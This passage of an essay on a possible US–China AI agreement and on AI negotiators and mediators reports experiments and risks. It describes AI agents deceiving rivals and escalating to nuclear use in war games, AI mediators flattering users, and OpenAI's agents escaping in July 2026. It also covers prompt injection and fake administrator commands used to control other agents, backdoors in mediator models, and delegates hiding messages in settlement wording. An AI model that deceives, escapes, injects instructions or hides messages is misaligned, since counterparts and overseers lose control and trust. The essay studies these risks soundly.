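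How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race looks. Suppose the winner of a race gets all the benefits of AI, unless a catastrophe leaves nobody with anything. Suppose also that the United States puts its chance of winning at 90%, and that a deal still carries the 15% risk of catastrophe that Kokotajlo gives. The table shows what share of the benefits the United States could take under a deal that both countries prefer to racing.

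| Risk of catastrophe from racing | China puts its own chance of winning at 10% | China puts it at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85–91% | No deal possible |
| 40% | 64–93% | 64–72% |
| 60% | 42–95% | 42–81% |

If the two countries shared the benefits in proportion to their computing power in 2040 under Plan A, the United States would get 64% of the total. It should accept this only if it puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at about 40% or more. That threshold falls to about 27% if a catastrophe would also harm each country by as much as the total benefits are worth. Kokotajlo puts the risk above 50%, so he has reason to find the terms generous, but an official who puts it at 20% would think the United States was giving up too much.

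Friedman is therefore too quick to say that common danger does not settle disputes over power. If the danger is great enough and both governments see it, they could both accept many different splits. However, the table counts only material benefits. Friedman argues that Chinese leaders may understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI of their own to stronger AI that foreigners inspect. The Communist Party values self-reliance and control at home for their own sake, and if inspection is itself a serious drawback, China would accept fewer of those splits.

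*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that China would have reason to accept a deal because it would be losing. It calls the status quo "terrible" for China and says that China's leaders will see this as American AI pulls ahead. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts this. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. A country that considers itself on the rise may not think it needs one of the most invasive treaties in history. Kokotajlo's side replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind always has more reason to want one.

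A deal also needs the agreement of the side that is ahead. The authors expect fierce opposition from the leading American companies, who stand to lose the most power, and the scenario assumes a wise president who overcomes it. Friedman objects that a president could not simply order all this. The companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts would hear the companies' complaints, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The worst case is the right-hand column of the table, where both governments think they are doing well, so neither sees itself as the one falling behind.

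Third countries have their own demands. Astral Codex Ten describes the other chipmaking countries as client states "on very short leashes", but Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to bargain hard over security and access to technology. Canada and Mongolia might object to hosting data centres that a great power has promised to destroy.

A government would also want to know how the parties would settle disputes before exposing its economy to a rival. *Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for offering nothing between an angry phone call and mutual destruction. Plan A's writers replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought even an unstructured deal was better than the status quo. This is a fair defence for someone who already wants the deal, but it doesn't help a negotiator in Beijing or Washington who has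 to explain at home what happens after the first serious disagreement.

### A deal for 2029 and a forecast for 2027

In Plan A, the two countries reach their agreement around 2029. In November 2026, several of the people behind it moved their forecasts for automated researchers earlier, to 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's speedup of AI research is five months ahead of what they had imagined in *AI 2027*, the project's earlier story about a disastrous race.

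If a well-funded programme to develop the monitoring devices had started in December 2026, it would have finished between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, probably after the devices were needed. A secret project using hidden chips could also move faster. If developers using all the chips could get from automated research to superintelligence in three months instead of a year, a secret project with 1.5% of them would need between two and five years. That would no longer be enough time for Plan A's decade of careful work.

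One advantage of an earlier deal is that there would be fewer chips to find, and fewer to use in a race if the deal failed. It would have to begin with existing checks, such as satellite images, sales records and on-site inspections. These are much better at confirming that a data centre is switched off than at showing that it is running only permitted work. Plan A opens with a temporary halt to all new training, so for the first year or two it would look a lot like MIRI's agreement, and the two camps could postpone their argument about when to resume.

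Friedman would start smaller, with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can take back. Arms control has usually grown this way, and it requires less of governments that distrust each other. But it is slow, and if the November forecasts are right, the first modest treaty might take effect after the period it was meant to govern.

Kokotajlo also told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that he may have been wrong to have nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American progress would also slow Chinese progress, which largely follows it, though American officials usually object that China would race ahead. One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80% of their computing power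 to serve customers and only 20% for research. Checking that rule would take many of the same devices as checking a treaty, so American inspectors could find out whether they work before any Chinese inspector had to rely on them.

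## How AI could help negotiators find a deal

The small treaties that Friedman favours might come too late because diplomats work slowly. AI could help them work faster and might let them be more honest with each other. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) points out that negotiations often miss the best outcome when time is short, there are many parties, or the parties can't exchange information openly. It proposes automated negotiation as a remedy and suggests it could help AI companies and countries find alternatives to racing.

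Delegates to UN climate talks may have only a few days to cover more than 120 agenda items and over 100,000 pages of material, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*. An agreement on AI might have fewer parties, but its terms would also depend on one another. Ten terms with four options each make more than a million possible packages, of which human negotiators might discuss a few dozen.

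A wider search helps because the parties care about different things. Suppose two governments disagree about how much AI training to allow and how often inspectors may visit. One cares four times as much about training as about visits, and the other has the opposite priorities. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 50% of what it wants, but each gets 80% if it gets its way on the issue it cares about more.

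To find that trade, they need to know each other's priorities, but revealing them is risky. A government that admits it doesn't mind inspections can no longer demand much in return for accepting them. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that bargainers therefore withhold information, bargain slowly and show resolve in ways that hurt themselves. Software might change this, because the parties could share their secrets with it and then delete it, whereas a human mediator can't be made to forget them.

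### A delegate for each side

An AI delegate negotiates for one party. A government would first give it documents such as past agreements and legal limits. The delegate would then ask officials about trade-offs, for example whether they would accept a higher limit on training in return for monthly inspections. It would use their answers to build a model of the government's priorities, which officials could check by seeing whether it ranked sample deals as they would.

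The delegate would then exchange proposals with the other side's delegate and consult the officials whenever an offer raised a question it couldn't answer confidently. The officials would still decide whether to sign. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, noted that two AI systems could exchange far more words than people would have the patience for.

Wiblin also suggested that a party could win trust by demonstrating how copies of its AI respond to particular bargains. This would show that a delegate keeps to a known rule. But in a negotiation, a rival with a copy could make it thousands of offers to find the worst one it would accept.

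AI delegates save time, but they don't make negotiations more honest. A loyal delegate will bluff when bluffing helps the side it represents, so two delegates that are good at bluffing might only reach deadlock sooner.

### A mediator for both

An AI mediator serves all the parties and proposes settlements. In Dafoe's version, each side tells the mediator in confidence what it wants, what resources it has and what it could expect without a deal, perhaps with proof. The mediator then looks for settlements that every side prefers to no deal. It picks one by a rule the parties accepted in advance, such as dividing the gains equally, and shows every party the same draft.

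In the earlier example of a prize worth 200, A would accept no less than 110 and B no less than 70. A mediator that knew both figures could immediately propose 120 for A and 80 for B.

If the parties reject a draft, the mediator can revise it, but every revision reveals something about their private objections. When a second draft is better for B than the first, A can infer that B complained and roughly what about. To protect confidences, the mediator should therefore listen for a long time and make few proposals.

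### The sealed box

Dafoe's more exotic idea is to have both sides' delegates bargain inside a box. Only a settlement or the message "no deal" can come out, so the delegates can speak freely without giving the other side anything it could use later.

The closest formal version comes from economics. An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to describe it, but a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, show that AI agents could solve this problem inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed to stop anyone, including the computer's owner, from seeing or altering what a program does. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) sets out the steps:

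1. The inventor and the buyer each send an AI agent into the secure hardware.
2. The inventor's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over the price.
3. If they agree, the hardware releases the idea and the commitment to pay at the same moment.
4. If they don't, it deletes everything, and the buyer learns nothing about the idea.

AI agents make mistakes and might offer too much or settle for too little. Stephenson and colleagues find that a cap on what the buyer's agent can spend and a minimum that the seller's agent can accept preserve most of the benefit. A government could set similar limits and enforce them with a short, ordinary program that people can check line by line. The program could block any settlement that went beyond what the government had authorised, however persuasive the other side's delegate had been.

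### Two governments and a limit on training

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a ceiling on the size of AI training runs, measured as a multiple of the largest run so far. The table gives invented positions for each country.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| In public | A ceiling of 2, with inspectors, and no extra chips for China | A ceiling of 8, no inspectors, and an end to American chip controls |
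| In the box: the ceiling | At most 3, or 4 if inspectors can visit China's largest data centres | At least 4 |
| In the box: other terms | Will sell more chips if inspectors can see where they go | Will admit inspectors in return for more chips |
| In the box: evidence | Its next planned run and tests of an unreleased model | Its stock of chips and its next planned run |

In public, the two sides look too far apart to agree. Inside the box, the delegates can find a package that suits both: a ceiling of 4, inspectors at China's largest data centres and a fixed number of extra chips. Neither leader has to suggest it first, and China doesn't have to say openly that it would accept foreign inspectors. Saying so would weaken its position if the talks then failed.

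The terms of the settlement are disclosed because officials have to approve and carry them out. The evidence stays hidden, as do the smallest number of chips that China would have accepted and whether the Americans would have sold more.

Even a perfectly secure box reveals some information through its answer. Suppose the ceiling is the only issue, the American delegate is allowed to accept one as high as 5, and the box finds a deal whenever one exists. If the answer is "no deal", the United States learns that China's minimum is above 5. A government that could walk away from any settlement might run the box repeatedly with different instructions, halving its uncertainty about the other side's limit each time. The two governments would need to limit the number of sessions.

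A delegate could also hide a message in the wording of a settlement. If it could choose among 1,024 equivalent phrasings, its choice could convey ten bits, enough to tell its own side roughly where the other side's limit lay. A fixed form with a few numbers to fill in would be much safer than free prose.

### What no procedure can achieve

A sealed box protects secrets, but it doesn't stop a government from giving its own delegate false instructions. Suppose the delegates in the example of the prize worth 200 divide the gains equally. If B pretends to need 85 instead of 70, its share rises from 80 to 87.5. But if A also claims to need 125, the two demands add up to 210, and the box reports "no deal" even though a deal would have benefited both sides.

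In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that bargainers can't generally escape this problem. They considered a seller with one indivisible object and a buyer who might want it. Each knows only its own value for the object. The two values are independent, and each could lie anywhere in a range that overlaps with the other's. Both parties care only about their average gain, and either can refuse to take part. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidizes it.

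The proof covers every possible procedure, including those that nobody has invented. If both sides bargain as cunningly as they can under some procedure, a machine could reproduce the result by asking each side for its true value and working out the bluffs that side would have made. Neither side would gain by lying to the machine, because it already bluffs for them. So if no procedure with honest reports can secure every worthwhile trade, no other procedure can either. A loyal AI delegate does much the same job as this machine, so the theorem still applies however clever the delegate is.

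An outsider could remove both sides' reasons to lie, but only with a large subsidy. It could charge the buyer whatever value the seller reported and pay the seller whatever value the buyer reported. Neither side's report would then affect its own price, so neither would have a reason to lie, and they would trade whenever the buyer's value was higher than the seller's. But on every trade the outsider would lose an amount equal to the whole gain from that trade. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average loss is 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough. Other countries might want to subsidise an agreement between Washington and Beijing, since it would make them safer too, but the cost could be enormous.

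### How much private information costs

In the same example, bargainers without a subsidy can use a split-the-difference auction. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two.

A buyer with value *v* who raises its bid *b* slightly wins a few more trades, each worth *v* − *b*. But it also pays half of the increase on every trade it would have made anyway. In the auction's linear equilibrium, sellers' prices are spread evenly from 1/4 upwards, so the benefit and the cost balance when *v* − *b* = ½(*b* − ¼). This gives

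*b* = ⅔*v* + 1/12

By the same reasoning, a seller with value *c* asks for ⅔*c* + ¼. The bid reaches the asking price only if *v* − *c* is at least ¼. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer bids about 0.48, so they miss a deal that would have benefited both.

Crawford (2015) reports in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* that the two sides trade in 28% of cases, although a trade would be worthwhile in 50%. Their average gain is 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 84%. They miss nearly half of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy could do better in this example. People seem to bargain roughly as the theory predicts, since subjects in the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* captured a large portion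 of the gains.

The auction is the best procedure here only because the values are uniform, and Crawford calls this a coincidence. With other patterns of values, an AI mediator might improve on the auction by choosing better rules. The unavoidable loss also varies. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that when the two values are independent, the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, and in the worst cases barely more than half.

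More strategic skill does not always produce more deals. Crawford also considers traders who reason only a step or two ahead. Those who assume that the other side names a price at random bargain too hard and trade only when the gap is at least 1/2. Traders who expect to meet them are more accommodating, and two of these traders make a deal whenever the gap is at least 1/6. AI delegates that reasoned all the way to the equilibrium would need a gap of 1/4, so they would miss some deals that this second group would make.

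It is unclear how closely the theorem fits negotiations between states, which can trade across many issues and may care about more than their average gain. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) lists international agreements among the multi-issue negotiations that private information can obstruct. But *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) shows that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough. A government that feared a catastrophe might well be that averse to risk.

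The theorem also assumes doubt about whether a deal is worthwhile. If everyone knew that the seller's value was below 0.4 and the buyer's above 0.6, both would always accept a fixed price of 0.5. Likewise, if both governments were sure that racing was much worse for them than some simple agreement, such as equal ceilings, they could sign it without learning anything about each other's limits. Private information hinders a deal most when at least one government might reasonably prefer to race.

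### Facts that an AI could check

The theorem depends on the parties' ability to misstate their values. An AI system that could check private facts inside the box would reduce that ability. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study software agents that can commit to disclosing private information only if certain conditions hold. They prove that, under some conditions, such agents can reach fully efficient outcomes without a mediator.

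The earlier example, in which A didn't know whether a contest would cost B 10 or 40, shows why proof is useful. If B's cost is 10 and B can prove it, A will offer 70. If B offers no proof, A can infer that B's cost is 40, offer 40 and expect B to accept. Neither case leads to a contest. However, if B's cost is 40, it may prefer that proof be impossible, because it would then have some chance of passing as strong. Governments with weak positions could therefore oppose the technology, although opposing it would suggest that they are weak.

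A government could let an AI system examine its chip purchase records, plans for the next training run or safety test results. It would be much harder for the system to establish how much China's leaders fear losing control of AI, or how much American officials value being ahead. It could look for evidence in internal memos, but officials who expected this would write them with that in mind. Checking the facts would narrow the dispute, but the parties could still lie about their priorities.

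### Whose hardware and whose model?

Intelligence agencies would have a strong motive to attack the box, because it would contain what each government most wanted to hide from the other. Both sides would also have to trust the hardware, but Beijing would suspect a secure chip from an American company and Washington would suspect a Chinese one. Stephenson and colleagues find that secure hardware can fully protect an invention only up to a certain value. Above that value, disclosing part of it is still better than disclosing nothing. Governments might therefore put their bargaining conditions in the box but leave out military secrets.

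The box also has to keep the delegates from escaping. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, neither government could assume that a capable delegate would stay inside.

A shared mediator also raises the problem of whether the parties can trust whoever made it. Wiblin suggests judging an AI mediator by its record, since the parties can test exactly the same model on many earlier disputes and see whether its decisions were fair. This is an advantage over human mediators. But the model might contain a backdoor, a hidden feature that changes its behaviour when a particular trigger appears, so it could be fair in every test and then favour whichever side knew the trigger. If each side brings its own delegate, they don't have to trust a common mediator, but they still have to trust the box.

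Even if a mediator's developer favours neither side, it may have interests of its own. Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a profit-maximising broker who controls the only channel for trade. In the uniform example, this broker allows a trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which cuts the total gains from 84% of what is possible to 50%. A company that charged for each settlement might similarly prefer a few lucrative deals to many modest ones. Having a public body run the mediator, or charging a fixed fee, would avoid that incentive.

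### Speaking for a divided government

A delegate has to represent its government faithfully, but a government may not have a single list of priorities. Suppose three departments rank three possible deals from best to worst. Commerce ranks them X, Y, Z; defence ranks them Y, Z, X; and the foreign ministry ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three departments prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No deal is the government's favourite, and a delegate that followed the majority could reach any of the three, depending on the order in which it compared them.

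AI might help a government's departments agree on a position before foreign talks begin. A facilitation system could interview dozens of officials privately and at the same time, map where they disagreed, and draft a common position for them to correct. This could save weeks of meetings, but someone with authority would still have to decide which department should give way.

Some leaders also prefer not to decide which concessions they would accept. A president may keep a coalition together by never saying, but a delegate can't work well without an answer. Giving one would create a record that could leak.

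Secrecy also makes the deal harder for the government to defend. If the box has deleted its records, nobody can show a sceptical legislature that a better deal was unavailable. The delegate could explain why the deal suits its own side, but revealing what the other side would have refused would break the secrecy that made the deal possible.

### What diplomats use AI for now

Diplomats already use AI, mostly for simpler work. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, said that one can ask an AI system to draft a diplomatic agreement and then to suggest how it could better reflect Russia's position. APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether he meant a Russian model, since he had recently described talking to Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's xAI. An envoy who discusses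 his negotiating position with a foreign company's chatbot risks exposing that position.

Dmitriev's method also helps only one side. It may produce better arguments for Russia, but it can't show what the other government would accept. The United Nations seems to use AI mainly for office work. *Секретариат ООН уже использует нейросети в своей работе, рассказали в МИД РФ* (Verpeta, 2026) reports that, according to a Russian foreign ministry official, the UN Secretariat uses it to translate, summarize meetings, and draft and search documents.

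In a climate pilot that the World Economic Forum describes, negotiators from nine African countries met in Bonn in July 2025 and used AI to organise their priorities and find common ground. The start-up that helped run the project says that coordination took 60% less time, but this figure comes from feedback after the sessions. The countries were also preparing a shared position, which is much easier than bargaining with a rival.

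Foreign ministries are likely to adopt AI slowly. In July 2026 Vietnam's ministry was still working towards a fully integrated "Digital Ministry" and preparing a generation of "digital diplomats", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam’s foreign ministry sets sights on digital ministry, diplomats* (2026). In late 2026 the AI Negotiation Forum, a group of practitioners and researchers, was surveying the profession about whether negotiators and diplomats were ready for AI.

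One government can adopt a drafting tool by itself, but a mediator or a sealed box is useless until both sides accept it. They would probably need to try it first on a minor issue. Washington and Beijing could reasonably start by using it to decide which AI accidents their new incident channel should cover. If the box failed or leaked, neither side would lose much, and they could still settle the issue through ordinary negotiation.

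## What tests of AI negotiators and mediators have found

Two governments would want to see an AI system's record before letting it mediate between them. So far, the evidence comes mostly from tests in which volunteers discussed politics or haggled online, or AI agents played games against one another. AI mediators have done well with people who had little to lose by agreeing. Results are mixed and sometimes alarming for AI agents that could gain by lying or attacking first.

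### Finding common ground

In the best-known experiment, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on more than 5,000 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

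Five people each spend five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to run a simulated election among the drafts. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner, which the system revises.

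To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and trained one member of each to write group statements. These members earned a generous bonus whenever their group preferred their statement to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The experiment did not include professional mediators. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while people needed several minutes.

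The discussions also changed some minds. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller camp's share from the larger one's, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and one split four to one scores 60. After mediation, the score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person in every five groups joining the majority. Another 372 people read each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups moved no closer to agreement. When the human mediator's statement won, groups converged about as much as they did with the machine. The quality of the mediation may therefore matter more than whether a machine or a person provides it.

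The Habermas Machine gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group. They made up 29% of the total but had a weight of about 36% in the revised statements, apparently because the minority had complained about the first draft. This is reassuring in a citizens' assembly, but in a negotiation it could reward whoever complains most. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note a related danger in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* A system that weighed how strongly people felt would invite them to exaggerate, whereas the Habermas Machine counts only how each person would rank the drafts.

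The DeepMind team repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions, including those on prisons and asylum policy. Opinions on Brexit did not shift, so the method may have the least effect on questions where people's views are most entrenched.

The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg questioned in 2025 what the preference for the machine's statements means. They suggested that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective, without understanding the choices its designers had made, according to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. A government is unlikely to place the same trust in a rival's model.

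*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Volunteers in experiments on AI mediation may therefore be more open to it than most people are. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's objection that a machine built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views through argument. Negotiators would worry less about this, because they want a text that both sides can sign. For them, the larger limitation of the experiments is that participants who endorsed a statement about the voting age did not commit themselves to anything.

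### Deals and disputes

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, recruited 344 Americans to haggle in pairs over a web domain that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business owner wanted. In half of the experiment, the pairs kept whatever deal they reached. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side confidentially after the deal and proposed a replacement, which took effect only if both accepted it.

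The pairs adopted the replacement 87% of the time. People who had the AI mediator rated their satisfaction 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. The proposals rarely changed the price but added other terms that the pairs had almost never thought to include. Older software had much less success with the same idea. In one earlier study, only 21 of the 163 pairs whose deals could be improved went on to improve them. That software relied on numerical preferences that people had stated before they negotiated, while a language model can ask them afterwards what they want.

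The timing also makes honesty safer. A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide the urgency while the price is still open, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can admit it, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko cite an earlier auction experiment in which suppliers could tell a buyer which site suited it best. They did so 42% of the time before the auction and 94% after winning it.

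Washington and Beijing could also sign a simple agreement first and then ask a mediator to improve it. But honesty would be riskier for them than it was for the domain's buyer. The sale price could not change without the buyer's consent, whereas a government can demand new terms or abandon a treaty, so it could still use a secret that the other side revealed after signing. The experimenters also told participants that they were not competing with each other for bonuses. And because nobody interviewed the comparison group, some of the extra satisfaction may have come from being interviewed.

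AI mediators have had less success with angry people. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller whose customer claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the customer. Each dispute had a GPT-5 mediator, an untrained human mediator, or no mediator.

The AI mediator calmed the sellers, whose negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 after it spoke. The human mediators had no clear effect. The AI also took 38% of its opportunities to suggest a trade-off, while the humans took 7%. But one side still walked away in 47% of the AI's disputes, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator. With only 50 to 59 disputes in each condition, these differences could easily be due to chance.

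An AI system can also make people more attached to their demands. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, prepared 38 students for an imaginary dispute with roommates about chores, noise and guests. About half talked to a system built on GPT-4o, and the rest to professional mediators. Afterward, both groups trusted the mediator more and were more confident of a good outcome. The AI system inferred the students' preferences more accurately than the professionals did.

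But 37% of the AI system's messages contained praise or reassurance, about twice the professionals' rate. Students who worked with it later rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while the professionals' students rated them as less important. The sample is small, and the praise may not have caused the difference. Still, an AI delegate that spent weeks telling officials their demands were reasonable could make those officials harder to satisfy. The flattery was easy to reduce, since new instructions cut it to 17% of messages.

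### The trial with climate negotiators

Working diplomats have taken part in at least one trial, the Bonn session for African climate negotiators. In an account published by the World Economic Forum, the founders of the start-up that helped run the session report that 91% of participants found insights they would otherwise have missed, and that empathy rose by 35%. These figures, like the reported time saving, are the participants' own impressions.

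The founders do not give the number of participants, compare them with negotiators who prepared without AI, or say whether anyone changed position or got a better result at the climate talks. Their account is good evidence that some diplomats will use such a tool and like it. A Gambian official said it felt like having someone in the room while negotiating alone, which may be valuable to a small delegation facing large ones. But the officials were working with allies, so nobody had a reason to mislead the system.

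### AI agents that bargain for someone

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and bargained with each other about 120,000 times over a chair, a lease and a job offer.

Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals. When the negotiation covered several issues, they also earned more points for themselves. Among the negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more. A government that judged candidates for its delegate by the terms of their completed deals would therefore pick a dominant one and overlook the talks that had failed.

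The competition also showed that agents can win in ways that have little to do with bargaining. One effective tactic was prompt injection, in which an agent slips instructions into its messages to control what the other agent does. A human diplomat would ignore such instructions. The risk that an AI delegate will follow them is another reason to enforce its limits with a simple program.

Even agents that bargain honestly may sign bad deals. In *TradeWar*, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) simulated six countries negotiating over tariffs and shares of each other's trade. The simulation carried out the deals they signed and calculated the effect on their economies. Agents that simply reasoned step by step reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1 on the benchmark's index of economic health. Some deals promised more goods than the exporter could supply, and others helped one country while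 causing shortages elsewhere.

Agents that kept records of how earlier deals had turned out scored 68.8. With 20 rounds of practice, they improved from 58.2 to 73.2. That is encouraging for trade, where countries make many agreements and can learn from the bad ones. Governments would have few chances to practise on treaties about advanced AI, but their delegates could rehearse in a simulation if both sides thought it realistic.

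### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then all move at once, and their promises are not binding. In 2022 Meta's system Cicero reached human-level play by combining a language model with a program that planned its moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues later found that Cicero succeeded mainly because of its better strategy rather than its communication.

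Cicero needed extensive training on human games of Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets ordinary language models play without special training. In the main test, each model played France 20 times against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better.

One result suggests that promises can restrain an AI agent. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew. When the researchers banned all negotiation, o3 beat the Chinese model Kimi K2 by 3.1 points. With negotiation, it led by only 0.65 points, which could be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, holding back lowered its score, and a government that wanted to win might train that reluctance out of its delegate.

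Their experiment on persuasion is less encouraging. They set up a position where every other player saw Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Lying and sincere apology worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake command from an administrator worked about as often as the best of these methods, and it shifted the other players' loyalties more than twice as much. The players Turkey tried to persuade all ran on Mistral-Small, a small model, and stronger models may be harder to fool.

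Human players of Diplomacy seem to succeed partly by giving each other useful information. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used AI to label eight tactics in a large collection of online games between people. All eight correlated with gaining territory. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Language models used a different mix of tactics, though training them on human games made their tactics more like people's.

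These correlations are weak, and causation may partly run the other way, because a player who is doing well has more allies to talk to. The eight tactics also leave out threats and lies, so although the study shows that friendly, informative players tend to do well, it doesn't show whether well-timed deception would help them do better.

### Does talking help?

Economists call a message cheap talk if it has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody. Such messages don't help in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but they may help when the game repeats. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small language models play ten rounds of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Half of the 19,200 pairs could exchange a one-sentence message before each round.

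Messages increased mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. With messages, players switched between cooperating and defecting from one round to the next 19% of the time, compared with 64% without them.

Much of that improvement came from two models, Qwen and Granite, switching less often once they could talk. Without messages, they switched in more than 90% of rounds, even in a game where cooperating was always the better move, so distrust cannot explain it. States rarely reverse their policies that often, so they would gain less from this steadying effect. Messages also made play less steady in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and story tested.

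Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a harsher game. In each round, every player either attacks or does nothing. The payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, but the first attack ends the game, so nobody can punish it later. The players' position is close to that of Fearon's gunslingers. Chupilkin ran each version 80 times.

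| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, no messages, unknown length | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| The same, with three players and no messages | 81.3% |
| Two players, no messages, a known end after ten rounds | 100% |

Messages helped prevent wars, although nothing forced the players to keep their word. Without messages, about half the wars began with both players attacking at once. Most of the wars that still broke out when players could exchange messages began with only one player attacking, which suggests that some players trusted an opponent that then attacked them.

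The result for three players supports Grace's view that it matters how few actors are involved. The last row is the most worrying for AI. In the final round, the players have no future rounds to consider, so both should attack. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A government that expected a rival to reach superintelligence by a particular date would have a similar reason to act early. Real deadlines are less exact, which should weaken this logic, though 65% of games with an unknown end still led to war.

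Chupilkin uses language models to explore theories about states, but does not claim that the models behave like states. The models were also trained on text about those theories, so a model's explanation that it must attack because the game is finite may repeat a textbook argument.

### Simulated nuclear crises

The results that point most strongly against cooperation come from war games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced an intended action and then secretly chose its actual one, which could be different. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

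Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a random accident in the simulation made an already extreme choice worse. Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from minimal ones to surrender, and no model chose any of them. When models de-escalated, they did so by using less force.

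The models also deceived each other. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced in 84% of cases, which made it look reliable. Once the crisis became nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. Payne found that conflict sped up when both sides were highly credible, although theories of deterrence generally treat credibility as a source of restraint.

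Models behaved differently in games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 was so passive in games without a time limit that it lost all of them, but it won 75% of its games with a deadline, sometimes by launching a sudden nuclear attack on an opponent that had learned to expect restraint. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not isolate the effect of time pressure. But Chupilkin's much simpler game provides some evidence of the same effect.

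These 21 games are limited evidence. Every game had a winner, so a model that made concessions moved closer to losing, whereas two governments bargaining over AI could both gain. Payne also did not compare the models with human players. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues did, and Payne reports that the language models in that study were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

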